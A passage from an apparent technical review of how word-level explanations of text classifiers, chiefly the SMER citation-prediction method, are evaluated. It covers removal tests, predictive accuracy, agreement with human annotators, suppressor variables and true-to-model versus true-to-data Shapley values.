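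In the film review, the upper and lower limits on the area are 2.04 and −2.21. After normalisation, SMER's order necessarily scores 1, ranking by absolute Shapley value scores 0.71, and a random order averages 0.52. If SMER's own experiment tracked the probability of being highly cited, the highest possible area was 0.50, and averaged LIME reached 96% of it. Allowing for a lower limit below zero would raise that percentage.

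### When the altered text is the problem

Edin and colleagues list other criticisms of removal tests, including that deletion can produce text unlike anything in the training data. A fall in the score may then reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the importance of the missing words. This is a serious concern for a neural network, but strangeness has no hidden effect on an averaging classifier, because the formula gives the exact score for any shortened text.

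Another criticism is that a removal test is itself a way of ranking words, so it may measure how closely an explanation matches the test's own ranking instead of how faithful it is. This is true of AOPC on the averaging classifier, where the test's own ranking is the order of the word scores. The classifier is therefore useful for checking removal tests. If a test rates another order above that of the word scores, as a test of the predicted class can, it measures something other than support for a fixed class.

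Some researchers try to avoid strange texts by removing words only partly or at random. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines one such method, in which a word's attribution score sets the chance of keeping it. Attribution methods with higher average scores keep more words, so comparing them this way partly measures how much text each one keeps. This would also affect SMER, whose word scores are printed as probabilities. The four words of the film review would have chances of 0.05, 0.50, 0.998 and 0.73 of being kept, and about 2.3 of them would survive on average. Halving every score would halve that average without changing the ranking of the words.

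Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that removal tests are unreliable for language models. A language model may still predict a sentiment when the text no longer contains any words that express one, because it draws on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer when the altered text looks unnatural. Such behaviour could be one reason DeepSeek's accuracy barely changed in Patil's experiment when the supporting words were removed.

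A poor result in a removal test can therefore mean that either the explanation or the test is bad. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tries to distinguish these cases using pairs of sentences for which the correct direction of change is known. The study examines attributions to features inside a language model. Its main check uses sentences that contain exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, and deletes that word. Removing a positive word should make the model's output less positive, so a test that can't detect this change is faulty.

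Documents must contain exactly one listed word because a second would still convey the sentiment after the first was deleted. In an averaging classifier, deleting a mildly positive word can even raise the logit if more strongly positive words remain, as it did in the four-word document.

The study's second check adds a short clause, such as "it was good", only to sentences that contain no listed word. This restriction matters for the same reason. If "good" scores 3 and "it" and "was" score 0, the clause raises the logit of a neutral four-word sentence from 0 to 0.43. But it lowers the logit of a four-word sentence that starts at 1.5 to 1.29, because the three new words average only 1.

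## Word scores compared with outcomes and human judgement

An exact word score describes a classifier, but a researcher who reads that "omicron" scores 0.998 probably wants to know whether papers about Omicron attract citations. In its description of SMER, Prague University of Economics and Business says only that the score shows how strongly a word is associated with high citation rates "within this model". How far that association holds for real citations depends partly on how well the model predicts them.

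### How well the classifier predicts citations

Dvořáčková and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen highly cited paper above a randomly chosen less cited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They computed it only on the 5% of papers in each test set with the most citations and the 5% with the fewest.

| Training papers | Test papers | Bag of words | Averaged embeddings |
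|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 2018 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 2017–2018 | 2019 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 2018–2019 | 2020 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 2019–2020 | Held-out papers from 2020, by citations in 2021 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The last row is the reference result from Dvořáčková and colleagues. An AUC over all papers would probably be lower, because the papers in the middle are harder to sort, and they say that the method can't reliably assess any given paper. The extreme tenth in that row has only about 170 papers by their published counts, so chance could easily explain the lead of 0.04 over the bag of words.

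In the third row, both classifiers learned from papers published before the pandemic and had to rank papers published during it. Neither did much better than guessing. Dvořáčková and colleagues think this is because researchers' interests had shifted. They also learned the word vectors from papers published in 2018 and 2019, before most pandemic terms existed, so missing vocabulary may have contributed.

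SMER's proof also holds for this failed classifier. The classifier's word scores average exactly to its logit for every paper from 2020, so they fully explain its ranking of those papers, but they don't help explain why other researchers cited some of them and not others.

The bag-of-words model had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.98 on test sets that included its training papers, but only between 0.60 and 0.79 on held-out papers from the same years. It had evidently memorised quirks of the training papers. Its coefficients are also exact contributions, and they describe these quirks as precisely as anything else it learned.

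### Word scores and later citations

Dvořáčková and colleagues also compared the word scores with citations directly. For each word, they calculated the share of 2019 and 2020 papers containing it that were highly cited in 2021. They then correlated these shares with the scores of the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring words. They did the same for the 200 words with the most extreme coefficients in a bag-of-words model. SMER's word scores had the higher correlation.

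Unlike the fidelity result, this is evidence about the world, but several features of the test make its strength hard to judge. The test leaves out the thousands of words in the middle, which tends to raise a correlation because what remains is mostly a contrast between two distant groups. Each method was tested on its own 200 words. As the formula is written, the shares also include the papers that the classifiers trained on. And the researchers chose the penalised version of each model because it correlated better with this same outcome, which inflates both correlations.

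The comparison is also a little unfair to the bag-of-words coefficients. A coefficient estimates what a word adds when all the other words stay the same, whereas the share of highly cited papers that contain a word also reflects everything else in those papers. A word could have a high share just because it often appears alongside words that predict citations, and a good bag-of-words model would then give it a coefficient near zero.

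Dvořáčková and colleagues put the base rate, the share of all papers that were highly cited, at about 0.57. But they define a highly cited paper as one with more citations than the median, so the share can't exceed 0.50. Their counts give 0.39 for citations in 2021. The published figure matches the share of papers that were *not* highly cited by 2020, so it is probably a slip. It doesn't affect the correlations, but it does affect which words appear to do better than average. For example, a word with a share of 0.50 is below the published base rate but above the corrected one.

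### Terms that were missing from the labelled papers

A further experiment looked at terms that first appeared in 2021 or later, after the papers that taught the classifier about citations. Dvořáčková and colleagues ranked them by multiplying each term's score, expressed as a probability, by the number of papers that contain it. Some of the top 15 were:

| Rank | Term | Score | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
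| 1 | omicron | 0.998 | 1,253 |
| 2 | b1351 (a virus variant) | 0.972 | 981 |
| 5 | vitt (a medical condition) | 0.844 | 205 |
| 12 | covishield (a vaccine) | 0.615 | 130 |
| 14 | b1526 (a virus variant) | 1.000 | 69 |

All 15 are recognisable pandemic topics, but the ranking mostly follows the number of papers. The term with the highest score of all comes fourteenth, and "vitt", with the second-lowest score of the 15, comes fifth. More than a thousand papers mention "omicron", so we would know it was a major topic without the classifier.

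The word vectors came from papers published up to 2022, so the scores were not forecasts made before the terms became prominent. The vector for "omicron", for example, came from papers that were already discussing omicron. The experiment had no citation counts for the new terms' papers to compare the scores with, and a domain expert judged the results instead. A stronger test would freeze the vectors at some date, score every new term, and check years later how both the low-scoring and high-scoring terms had fared.

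A small check compares predicted impact for whole papers with journal impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal. Eight of the papers with the highest predicted impact had appeared in journals with an impact factor, and seven of those journals were above the median for the corpus. If each had an even chance of being above the median, a result at least this good would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the papers themselves were cited.

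### Agreement with human annotators

People can also judge word scores by reading them, which is the usual check when there is no outcome to compare them with. In the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) trained logistic regression on vectors from Llama 2 7B, a small language model. They put each sentence into a prompt that asked for its category, and took the vector from which the model would have predicted its answer. With 100 labelled examples, accuracy averaged 0.80 over 17 tasks, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4 without examples.

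To explain decisions on financial news, they deleted each word in turn and recorded the change in the classifier's score. For this they used a simplified classifier that compressed the 4,096 coordinates to ten and lost about 1% in accuracy. The explanations were fairly stable, in that classifiers trained on different sets of 30 examples gave similar importance to the words that mattered most.

Buckmann and Hill then independently marked the positive and negative words in 30 sentences. The rank correlation between the first annotator's marks and the deletion effects was 0.31. The correlation rose to 0.66 when they deleted whole grammatical phrases instead of single words. They suspect that deleting single words left ungrammatical sentences, which disturbed the scores. They also warn that phrases were hard to label, because some deletions left a sentence that made no sense or had changed its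 subject.

Part of the rise may be an effect of the statistic. One of their sentences, "Operating profit rose from EUR 1.94 mn to EUR 2.45 mn", has twelve words and symbols, counting the full stop. If an annotator gives two of them the same positive mark and the other ten a zero, an explanation that ranks those two highest can still reach a correlation of only 0.65, because it also ranks the other ten, which the annotator left tied. If the sentence has four phrases and the annotator marks one, the maximum is 0.77. A correlation of 0.31 is therefore less bad than it seems, and the two figures are not quite comparable.

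The correlations measure how plausible the explanations are, not whether they are faithful. The word version and the phrase version both accurately report how their own deletions change the same classifier's score, yet one agrees with the annotator twice as well as the other. If "rose" had little effect in the sentence above, the explanation might still be right, since the two amounts also show that profit went up.

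Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, studied word attributions for a neural network that classifies film reviews. They compared these with AFINN, a list of English words that people rated for sentiment from −5 to +5. A word scored highly if its attribution was often among the five most favourable in a review and seldom among the five least favourable. When they excluded words that rarely appeared in either group, the correlation between the scores and the AFINN ratings was between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on the attribution method.

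The disagreements are more interesting than the correlation because they reveal patterns that perfect agreement with the dictionary would have hidden. With integrated gradients, the method that agreed best with AFINN, the most favourable "word" was "7", which was in the top five every time it occurred but is neutral in AFINN. Reviewers were presumably writing "7/10", in which case the network had found a very good predictor that no sentiment dictionary would contain. "Save" counted strongly against a film despite its AFINN rating of +2, perhaps because reviewers advise readers to save their money.

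### An unrelated word with a large weight

It is tempting to read a linear weight as a sign that the word goes with the outcome. That can be wrong even when the model is perfect. Suppose that papers reporting a clinical trial are highly cited and other papers are not, and that authors of both kinds are equally fond of the phrase "trial and error". There are then four kinds of abstract, which we can take to be equally common:

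| Abstract | Count of "trial" | Count of "error" | "trial" minus "error" | Highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a trial nor the phrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Only the phrase | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Only a trial | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A trial and the phrase | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

A linear scorer with weight 1 on "trial" and −1 on "error" classifies every abstract correctly. Half the abstracts that contain "error" are highly cited, and so are half of those that don't, so the word on its own does not predict citations. Its weight has the same magnitude as that of "trial" because it cancels the mentions of "trial" that come from the phrase "trial and error".

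Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the same algebra in general form: if x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, then x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal s exactly, although x₂ contains none of it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, also revisit a noisier example from a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. The outcome z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two inputs are

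x₁ = z + h₁ and x₂ = h₂,

where h₁ and h₂ are noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The second input is unrelated to z. But it does allow a prediction of the noise in the first, and the best linear prediction of h₁ is (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂. Subtracting it gives the best scorer, up to a constant factor:

x₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses c = 0.8 and standard deviations of 1 in its illustration, which gives weights of 1 and −0.8. The remaining noise then has a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1, which raises accuracy from 84% with x₁ alone to 95%. If s₂ is 0.5, the second weight becomes −1.6, so the unrelated input has the weight that is larger in magnitude. Haufe and colleagues note that such a weight can be arbitrarily large. Its size depends partly on units, though, because the typical size of the contribution (weight times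 value) is 0.8 in both cases.

Word contributions have the same problem, and so do the fitted alternatives. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed many explanation methods on examples of this type. According to Haufe and colleagues, Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients all gave importance to the suppressor. Removal tests don't detect the problem either. Deleting "error" from an abstract that contains only the phrase raises the score from 0 to 1 and makes the classifier wrong, but doesn't gain the paper any citations. A removal test would still count "error" as important because the score changed.

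Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to have what they call the statistical association property, which means that a method gives importance only to inputs associated with the outcome. They argue that debugging a model, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change in the world all depend on this property. SMER does not guarantee it. The comparison with citation shares is in effect a test of the property on 200 words, and the positive correlation suggests that the most extreme words are not mainly suppressors. The embeddings may help prevent suppressors, because if "trial" and "error" often occurred together, they would probably have fairly similar vectors, and the classifier would then struggle to give them opposite scores.

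The activation pattern is a remedy for linear models. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that add up curves instead of straight lines. In a presentation of this work, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give the linear version as the covariance of an input with the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the four abstracts this is 1 for "trial" and 0 for "error", which is what a reader interested in citations would want. But the pattern values no longer add up exactly to the model's score. For the abstract with only the phrase, they would add up to 1, while the score is 0.

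A word's association with the outcome can also mislead when considered alone. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that inputs can be informative together even when each is uninformative alone. In the example, only "trial" is informative alone, but "error" becomes informative once the count of "trial" is known. Abstracts that contain "trial" exactly once are highly cited if and only if they don't contain "error". A list that scores "error" zero therefore leaves out something the classifier needs.

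### A benchmark with known words

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built a text dataset in which they controlled which words are associated with the label. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The task is to tell the versions apart, and only the altered words can help, because the rest are the same in all three. In a second dataset, they changed only the words that refer to the subject of the sentence, so "Aunt" did not change.

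They trained several versions of BERT and applied eight attribution methods. They graded each explanation by the share of its total importance that fell on the altered words. On the first dataset, every trained version classified at least 98.7% of test sentences correctly, but no method matched a baseline that ignores BERT and scores each word by its covariance with the label. On the second dataset, most methods put less than a quarter of the importance on the altered words. These grades depend on how many words were altered. In the sentence about the aunt, the second dataset alters two of the seven words, so giving every word the same importance would get a grade of 0.29.

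The baseline that scored best doesn't use the model, so it can't be faithful to it, and it would give the same explanation for a classifier that guessed at random. Wilming and colleagues state that they measure correctness with respect to the data. If BERT had learned from its original training texts to associate "heart" with women, and still relied on this a little, an explanation that highlighted "heart" would be faithful but would score lower. They found that explanations scored better for a small attention model trained only on these sentences, which is consistent with the idea that some of BERT's low scores come from its earlier training.

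### True to the model or true to the data

One reply to Haufe and colleagues is that the weight of −1 on "error" is correct, because the scorer subtracts one for each occurrence. Someone who wants to predict the scorer's output, or find out how to manipulate it, needs to know that. Haufe and colleagues would answer that the score does not vary with "error" in real abstracts, because the word appears together with an extra "trial" and the two cancel. Both claims are true, since the first is about changing a single word in a text and the second is about texts as people write them.

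*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) works through the same choice for Shapley values when inputs are correlated. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that interventional Shapley values break the link between the inputs and credit only those that the model uses, while observational ones account for the correlation. Suppose "spike" and "protein" always occur together, and a classifier has weight 2 on "spike" and 0 on "protein". Interventional values give all the credit to "spike", while observational values give half to each word. Weights of 1 and 1, or 0 and 2, would give the same predictions on every such text, so the data can't determine which word deserves the credit.

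However, observational values do not eliminate suppression. For the abstract that contains only "trial and error", "error" has an interventional value of −0.5 and an observational value of −0.25, which is closer to zero but still nonzero.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* found that interventional values were better for changing a model's prediction. Observational values were better for discovering which genes truly mattered in a study of gene activity, at least when the model was sparse and had picked one gene from each correlated group. With a model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs, the interventional values recovered more of the true genes too. SMER's classifier does something similar, because words with similar embeddings must have similar scores. This could be why its word scores matched later citations better than the bag-of-words coefficients did, even though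 each set describes its own model exactly.
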